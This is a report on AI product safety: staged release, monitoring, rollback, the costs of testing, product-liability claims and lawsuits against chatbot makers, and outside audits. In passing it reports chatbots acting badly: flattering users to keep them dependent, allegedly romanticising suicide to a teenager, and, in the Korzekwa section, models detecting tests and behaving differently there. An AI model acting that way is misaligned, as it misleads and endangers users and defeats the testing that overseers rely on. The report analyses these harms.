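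The approval expires. Srivastava suggests a maximum of 90 days when the possible harm is severe and monitoring might detect it too late, which would be just long enough for the adviser's pilot. Evidence can also expire early if the product changes, depending on how closely the evidence is tied to the part that changed. A major update to the model would invalidate the 3,000 conversations and leave the claim they support unresolved again. A new type of order form at the pharmacy would require repeating only the order tests. The maker of the adviser therefore needs to know when its supplier changes the model, and ideally to control when the adviser switches to the new version.

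No evidence yet shows that either method leads to better decisions. Srivastava, an independent researcher, lists seven hypotheses about R-BED and has tested none of them. Palia and colleagues warn that their record could become "compliance theater" if companies reward people for completing it. Both acknowledge that good paperwork can't fix a bad test. The strongest reason to use such a record is that the company has to write down what it doesn't know and who decided to go ahead anyway.

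### Staged release, monitoring and rollback

A staged release gives the product to a small group before everyone else. The adviser's pilot would produce 24,000 weeks of use. The table shows what this much use could reveal about a serious harm, assuming each week carries the same risk.

| Rate of harm per user per week | Expected cases in the pilot | Chance of at least one case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 24 | Almost 100% |
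| 1 in 10,000 | 2.4 | 91% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.24 | 21% |

A pilot can reveal fairly common problems that the tests didn't cover, such as users holding the packet too far from the camera. It will probably miss a harm that is very rare or takes a year to develop. It can also miss a harm that looks like ordinary illness, because some older people on blood thinners have serious bleeds even if they don't use the app. The company could randomly choose which pharmacies start first and use the others as a control group.

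The choice of early users matters as much as their number. Anthropic first offered Claude Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5, to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems, and planned to widen access later. That suits a product whose main danger is misuse, because those organisations have the least reason to misuse it. The adviser's first users should be people whose pharmacist knows them. Their results will look better than those of people who have nobody to ask, so the adviser needs to be checked again each time access widens.

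Monitoring continues after launch and covers far more people than any trial. Complaints alone are a poor way to monitor a product. OpenAI tests its models' accuracy partly on conversations in which users had reported factual errors, but the man with the sore knee would have had no error to report. The adviser's maker should also have pharmacists read a random sample of conversations, with users' consent, and phone some of those users a week later. Williams and Scurrell cite research finding that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the American drug regulator had a plan for monitoring after release.

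Noticing a dangerous answer helps the user only if somebody acts in time. Srivastava calculates the share of failures that monitoring contains by multiplying three probabilities. If the adviser's staff notice 60% of dangerous answers, reach half of those users before they act, and persuade 90% of the people they reach, the result is:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.90 = 27%

If the failures that staff notice are as dangerous as the ones they miss, monitoring would prevent about a quarter of the harm. A team that reads conversations once a month might notice just as many failures but prevent almost none of the harm, though it could still protect later users.

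Rollback replaces a bad version with an earlier one. It quickly removes a fault that an update introduced, as long as the earlier version was safe, but it cannot take back advice that people have already followed. OpenAI's April 2025 rollback restored a version of ChatGPT that was itself too flattering. A new product has no earlier version, so its maker can only switch off a feature or the whole service. For the adviser, that could leave people without reminders they depend on, so the company should have a pharmacist's phone number and a printed medicine list ready for them. It should also practise the shutdown before launch and time it.

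### Who takes the first risks

The best argument for releasing early is that only release shows how people really use a product. Palia and colleagues accept that realistic users, rare combinations of events and gradual changes in use may be impossible to observe before launch. Tests also mostly cover the problems their designers thought of. A pharmacist may not imagine that a couple will share one account and mix up their tablets, but the problem would soon appear if a few hundred couples used the product.

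But early users then bear the risk of the experiment, often without knowing there is one. If the adviser seriously harms one user in 10,000 each week, a 12-week pilot would harm two or three people. Releasing it at once to a million people would harm about 100 a week until somebody noticed and stopped it. So the argument for learning from real use supports a small, closely monitored release much better than a large one. It also doesn't excuse a company from looking first for problems it could find more safely. A trial with invented situations would reveal many misunderstandings without anybody taking the wrong tablet.

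The two or three people in the pilot still matter. Medical researchers protect participants by asking for consent, watching them closely and agreeing in advance when to stop. An AI company can do the same, and tell early users what it doesn't yet know about the product and who will help if something goes wrong. Young children can't weigh such a risk, and people in a mental-health crisis may not be able to, so neither group should be the first to try a product whose failures could do irreversible harm. Both groups will use the finished product anyway, so leaving them out of all research would not protect them. They need supervised studies of their own, with a clinician or parent present.

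A company can be much less cautious when mistakes are easy to notice and undo. It can reasonably release a new recipe feature to 1% of its users without a trial and see what they complain about.

### Cost and delay

Much of this testing is cheaper than it sounds. The 1,298 participants in the Oxford trial received £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total, although the researchers' time will have cost far more. The adviser's pharmacists would need 400 hours to grade 6,000 conversations at four minutes each, or about ten weeks of work for one person. Paying 600 older people £30 each for the trial would cost £18,000. The largest expense would be staff to answer crisis calls at night, whom the company would have to pay for as long as it sells the app.

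Delay is the harder problem, especially for general-purpose assistants. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model in May and June 2026 and replaced it in August. A three-month trial of each version would have finished after the next one arrived. Rules for when evidence expires can help. A company could run the automated tests on every update and repeat the trial only when a major change affects something the earlier result depended on. It can also reserve the most expensive tests for uses with the worst consequences, such as health advice and conversations with people in crisis, and rely on user complaints to find problems in low-stakes uses such as invoice sorting.

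A small company might not be able to afford even that. Its supplier could help by publishing tests that customers can run on their own products, or the company could start with fewer features. If the adviser only reminded people to take their tablets, with no chat or ordering, the company would need no crisis staff and could skip most of the tests.

Delaying the launch can also harm users. If the adviser really does help people make safe choices 6 percentage points more often, every month of delay leaves some of them making mistakes it would have prevented. But the company knows about that benefit only from its trial, which also gave it reason to fear that the app makes people with memory problems less safe.

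## Who answers for an unsafe product

Suppose the man with the sore knee recovers and sues the company behind the app. In most American states he could make several claims at once. The rules vary by state, but he would generally have to show the following.

| Claim | What he has to show | What he could point to |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | The design made the product unreasonably dangerous and caused his injury | The instruction to be brief, and no question about other medicines |
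| Failure to warn | The company knew or should have known of the danger and didn't warn him adequately, and a warning would have prevented the injury | An answer that doesn't mention blood thinners |
| Negligence | The company owed him a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would, and so caused his injury | No test with users who leave out a medicine |
| Deceptive claims of safety | The company misled its customers, and he suffered a loss as a result | An advertisement for "a doctor in your pocket" |

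A design claim usually involves strict liability, which means he wouldn't have to prove that the company was careless.

### "It worked as designed"

An engineer who searched the app's logs would have found no fault. That is a good answer to a manufacturing defect claim, where one item, such as a cracked bottle, differs from what the maker intended. But a design claim is about a product that matches the maker's intentions, so proof that the model worked as designed only confirms that the company chose the design the man is complaining about.

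Courts judge a design mainly by asking whether the product was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, or by weighing its risks against its benefits, often by comparing it with a safer alternative. In California, once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the company may have to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. Courts also consider warnings, default settings, safeguards and foreseeable misuse, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers.

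In the man's case, the obvious alternative is an app that asks about other medicines before it gives a dose. The company might reply that people abandon apps that ask too many questions. That could be true, but the company would need evidence, such as a comparison of the two versions.

The man would also have to prove that the design caused the bleeding, which can be harder than proving that the design was poor. He would have to show, for example, that he would have remembered the warfarin if the app had asked. A claim for failure to warn raises a similar problem. In Florida, for example, a customer who never read a product's label can't win a claim based on what the label left out. A chatbot company would find it harder to use that defence, because the man did read the answer, which is where the warning belonged.

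Deception claims avoid some of these difficulties. An attorney general can usually bring one without proving how a particular customer was injured, and the claim doesn't depend on whether a chatbot is legally a product. This may be one reason the states suing OpenAI have relied so heavily on these claims.

### Is a chatbot a product?

Strict liability applies to products, and OpenAI calls ChatGPT a service in its court filings, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). If OpenAI wins that argument, the claimants could still sue for negligence, but they would have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

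The best-known ruling on this question is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI after her son, Sewell Setzer III, died. The company argued that its app was a service and that words and ideas are not products. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed.

Courts generally don't treat words and ideas as products. One court rejected a product liability claim over a video game that had allegedly inspired a player to stab the claimant's son. In 2022, however, a Florida court treated the ride-hailing app Lyft as a product. The claimant, who had been hit by a Lyft driver, objected to how the app worked, saying it had distracted the driver.

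The judge in Garcia's case made the same distinction, treating Character.AI as a product for claims about its design but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. The alleged design defects included the lack of an age check, characters that imitated human mannerisms, and no way for users to exclude indecent content or report a problem. The judge reasoned that Setzer's harmful conversations had been possible only because of these defects. Chambers sees the decision as extending to chatbots an approach that courts had already used for social media.

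The ruling came early in the case, so the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. She also declined to decide at that stage whether a chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment. According to National Law Review, the court refused to let the defendants appeal early in July 2025. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

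The distinction between design and words is also harder to apply to a chatbot than to Lyft. A missing age check is plainly a design choice, but sycophancy shows up only in what the model writes, so OpenAI could argue that a complaint about it is about words. However, OpenAI chose the reward signals that made ChatGPT more flattering, and that choice affected conversations on every subject, so to that extent it seems right to call sycophancy a design choice. That argument would be less convincing for a single bad sentence that nobody can trace to a decision about training or instructions.

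The judge also let Garcia sue Google as a component maker. Garcia alleged that Google had built the original model and helped integrate it into Character.AI. Under Florida law, a supplier can be liable if its component is defective, or if it substantially participates in integrating the component and the integration makes the finished product defective. A developer that only sells access to a model through an API has done less than Google allegedly did, so the ruling doesn't settle whether that developer would be liable.

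### The states' cases against OpenAI

At least ten states have sued OpenAI. Florida sued first, on 1 June 2026, and also named Sam Altman as a defendant. The state alleges that OpenAI and Altman put speed and profit ahead of safety, ignored warnings from inside and outside the company, and falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe. It wants damages and an end to these practices, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). State prosecutors had already opened a criminal investigation after reading ChatGPT's conversations with the gunman who killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025.

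In September a federal judge sent the state's civil case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Later that month Florida asked for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and require it to keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The demand about minors fits a consumer case well. It is harder to see how a law against deceptive trade practices would justify controlling models that OpenAI hasn't yet sold to anyone.

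Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, although each state filed in its own court. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. They cite the age rating OpenAI chose for its app, guardrails that users can easily get around, and a broader claim that ChatGPT is trustworthy and reliable.

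The states also argue that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitated emotion to make people dependent on ChatGPT, and that it collected children's data without proper consent. Iowa has a separate claim about how OpenAI tested autonomous agents.

Texas sued OpenAI and Altman on 23 October. It alleges that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

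The deception claims will depend partly on what OpenAI told the public and when. In 2025 the company acknowledged that its safety training may degrade in long conversations. This acknowledgment should help it defend against claims that it hid the problem after that. But it will also make it harder for OpenAI to argue in a negligence case that it couldn't have foreseen harm from a long conversation.

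### Claims by families and users

In February 2026 a California court grouped twelve private cases against OpenAI under the name *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. By 1 December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Most allege strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death. Judge Ethan Schulman is overseeing the cases, and a central question is still whether ChatGPT is a product or a service.

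One of the newest claims comes from the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. He alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death when his son expressed suicidal thoughts, and did not end the conversation or alert anyone. He also alleges that it later helped his son schedule social media posts to appear after the boy's death. If that is accurate, part of the danger came from ChatGPT helping with an ordinary task that it should have connected to what the boy had already told it.

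McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes an earlier lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT caused the mental illness and suicide of Zane Shamblin, 23, after OpenAI upgraded it to GPT-4o. The court would have to separate any effect of the upgrade from whatever else was happening in his life. Population studies of chatbots and loneliness can't isolate that effect in one person, though a full record of his conversations might help.

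Other claimants allege physical harm from bad advice. Pu and colleagues cite a lawsuit over a pulmonary embolism, which appears to have been filed by a Florida pastor who says ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*).

A separate federal case in California concerns a murder-suicide. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause the case while a similar state case went ahead, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. He did not decide whether OpenAI was at fault.

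### How OpenAI has answered

*OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025) reports that OpenAI, in a case about a California teenager's suicide, argued that the boy's own misuse of ChatGPT had caused his actions. Breaking the terms of use may count against a claimant, but it doesn't necessarily defeat a design claim if the company could have foreseen the breach. OpenAI estimates that many people discuss suicide with ChatGPT, so it would be hard to call such use unforeseeable. Whether a particular safeguard would have saved this boy is a separate question.

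OpenAI has a stronger argument in the cases about the Florida State University shooting. It says it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October it asked a federal court to dismiss three of the suits, arguing that a chatbot isn't liable when a criminal uses factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

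A company is harder to hold responsible for a crime that someone else chose to commit. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about phishing applies here, since a model often lacks the information to predict what a person will do with an ordinary fact. The case against the company would be stronger if the conversation had revealed the person's plan.

### What the law requires before launch

Lawsuits can compensate people and may make companies more careful, but somebody has already been hurt by the time one begins. Some laws also impose duties before any harm occurs.

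California's SB 243 has applied to companion chatbots since January 2026. As passed, it requires operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break. Before a chatbot talks to users, its operator must have a published procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts, including referrals to crisis services, but it doesn't have to prove that the procedure works.

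The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. *The Conscience Fallacy* notes that the directive treats AI systems as products and their providers as manufacturers. Europeans should therefore be able to avoid much of the American argument about whether AI systems are services. Claimants must still prove a defect, an injury and a link between them, but they don't have to prove carelessness. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect if one is likely and the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The man with the sore knee would benefit from both rules, because he has no access to the system prompt.

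American medical device law can require evidence before a product is sold. It generally covers software that its maker intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, with exceptions such as software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle. Many low-risk devices need no review before sale. Most moderate-risk devices need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), based on a comparison with a similar device already on the market. The riskiest need FDA approval, which requires evidence that they are safe and effective.

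A product's intended use depends largely on how its maker describes it. The hypothetical medication adviser for older people would probably count as a medical device, because its maker sells it for treatment decisions. A general-purpose assistant may fall outside these rules even when it answers the same question about warfarin.

| Law | Evidence needed before launch | What happens after harm |
|---|---|---|
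| California's SB 243 | A published procedure, but no proof that it works | An injured user can sue |
| EU Product Liability Directive | None | An injured person can claim compensation without proving carelessness |
| US medical device law | Often, depending on the risk | The FDA can require reports and recalls |
| EU AI Act and California's SB 53, for the most capable models | Mostly the developer's own assessments | Developers must report serious incidents |

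The last row covers laws aimed mainly at very large risks. Belli (2026) points out in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* that under both laws a company largely chooses its own method and decides what counts as harmful behaviour. A developer could therefore comply with both laws and still have no evidence about people who forget to mention a medicine.

### Pressure to release and to keep users

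Companies' own documents show some of the pressure against longer testing. OpenAI's "Code Orange" memo set a target for more daily users. *It's Time for Accountability* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) reports that leaked Meta documents described training chatbots to message users first to "improve re-engagement and user retention". The documents show staff at both companies working towards numbers that can rise when a lonely person becomes more dependent, though they don't prove that any particular user was harmed.

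Garcia (2025) told the Senate Judiciary Committee about chatbot memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". She spoke as a bereaved parent and a claimant, so her testimony is not independent evidence of what companies intended. In her lawsuit, she alleged more specifically that Character.AI's founders had left Google partly to get around its safety procedures while protecting its brand. If that is true, Google's caution only moved the risk to a smaller company.

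The eight states allege that OpenAI rushed from one model to the next without enough safety testing, and that it never kept a promise to spend a larger share of its computing power on safety research. No court has tested those claims yet, although OpenAI's frequent changes to ChatGPT's default model are on public record.

Lawsuits can also discourage companies from documenting the dangers of their products. Garcia used Google's internal research on the dangers of its models to argue that Google knew Character.AI was defective. The judge found this plausible if her allegations were true. A cautious lawyer might conclude that employees should write fewer reports about danger. Ignorance isn't a reliable defence to negligence, because a court can ask what the company should have known, but plaintiffs would have less evidence if the reports were never written.

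### A duty of care and outside audits

A law that required certain tests would make it harder for companies to avoid finding out that their products are unsafe. No federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to give these companies a duty to prevent reasonably foreseeable harm to minors, test for it and publish the results. The group argues that voluntary promises are too easy to drop, and says large AI companies have kept only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023.

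It also argues that under such a law OpenAI could probably have caught the missing crisis referrals in ChatGPT for Teens before release. That is plausible, because Common Sense Media found them with 201 prompts. But even when a company finds a problem, a duty of "reasonable" care leaves a court to judge, perhaps years later, whether it could launch anyway, unless lawmakers or a regulator also set limits. The proposal also covers only minors, so it wouldn't help the man with the sore knee or older people who need help with their medicines.

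Belli argues for outside audits, partly from experience. He co-founded Twitter's machine-learning ethics team in 2017, when social media companies were beginning to give researchers access to internal data. Because the access was voluntary, companies could withdraw it. In 2023 Twitter ended academics' free access to its data and began charging up to tens of thousands of dollars a month.

Chatbots are even harder to study from outside, since only the user and the company can see a conversation. An auditor with legal access could read the system prompt, check which version of the model was running, and compare test results with a sample of real use. Researchers have struggled to do all three with ChatGPT. The audit would need strict privacy rules, because the conversations that matter most are often the most private.

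Belli compares this with European food law, which defines "safe" and has national authorities check samples. The comparison works well for the inspector's independence but less well for the test itself. A food inspector can measure a known contaminant against a fixed limit, but there is no agreed limit for missed warnings in a chatbot. A company may also change the chatbot a week after the audit, so auditors would need the power to repeat important tests after major updates.

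*Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) raises a more basic objection to treating AI like other products. Korzekwa argues that a finished system's behaviour in tests doesn't reliably show how it will behave after release. In one simulation, digital organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop reproducing there, which kept the researcher from removing them. Korzekwa also argues that an advanced AI could do serious harm during development, before there is any product to approve.

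The first point has become more persuasive as models have got better at detecting when they are being tested. It justifies monitoring products after launch and being careful about how much a clean test result proves, but it is a weaker reason to skip the tests, since any realistic trial with people who take other medicines would reveal the ibuprofen app's fault. The second point matters more for systems that can act on their own than for an app that gives advice. Korzekwa accepts that rules modelled on product safety could still be part of a good approach, and they seem a sensible place to start for consumer harm.

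Liability could also make companies withdraw useful services. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, raises the possibility that claimants' lawyers will "overrun and extinguish the AI industry", though he thinks early victories may give claimants false hope. The industry shows little sign of disappearing, but the risk is greater for a small company that can't afford a long case, even one it would win. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to minors after families sued. Whether that was a loss depends on what those teenagers would have used instead, which nobody has measured well.

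Clear testing standards could reduce this risk. Companies would know what they had to do, and a small developer could decide whether it could afford it. If a company passed the required tests and kept monitoring its product, the law could give it some protection from lawsuits. Makers of the riskiest medical devices are already protected from many state injury claims once the FDA has approved their devices. But people injured in a way the tests missed might get no compensation. The man with the sore knee would be one of them if the tests covered only whether an app gave the correct dose.
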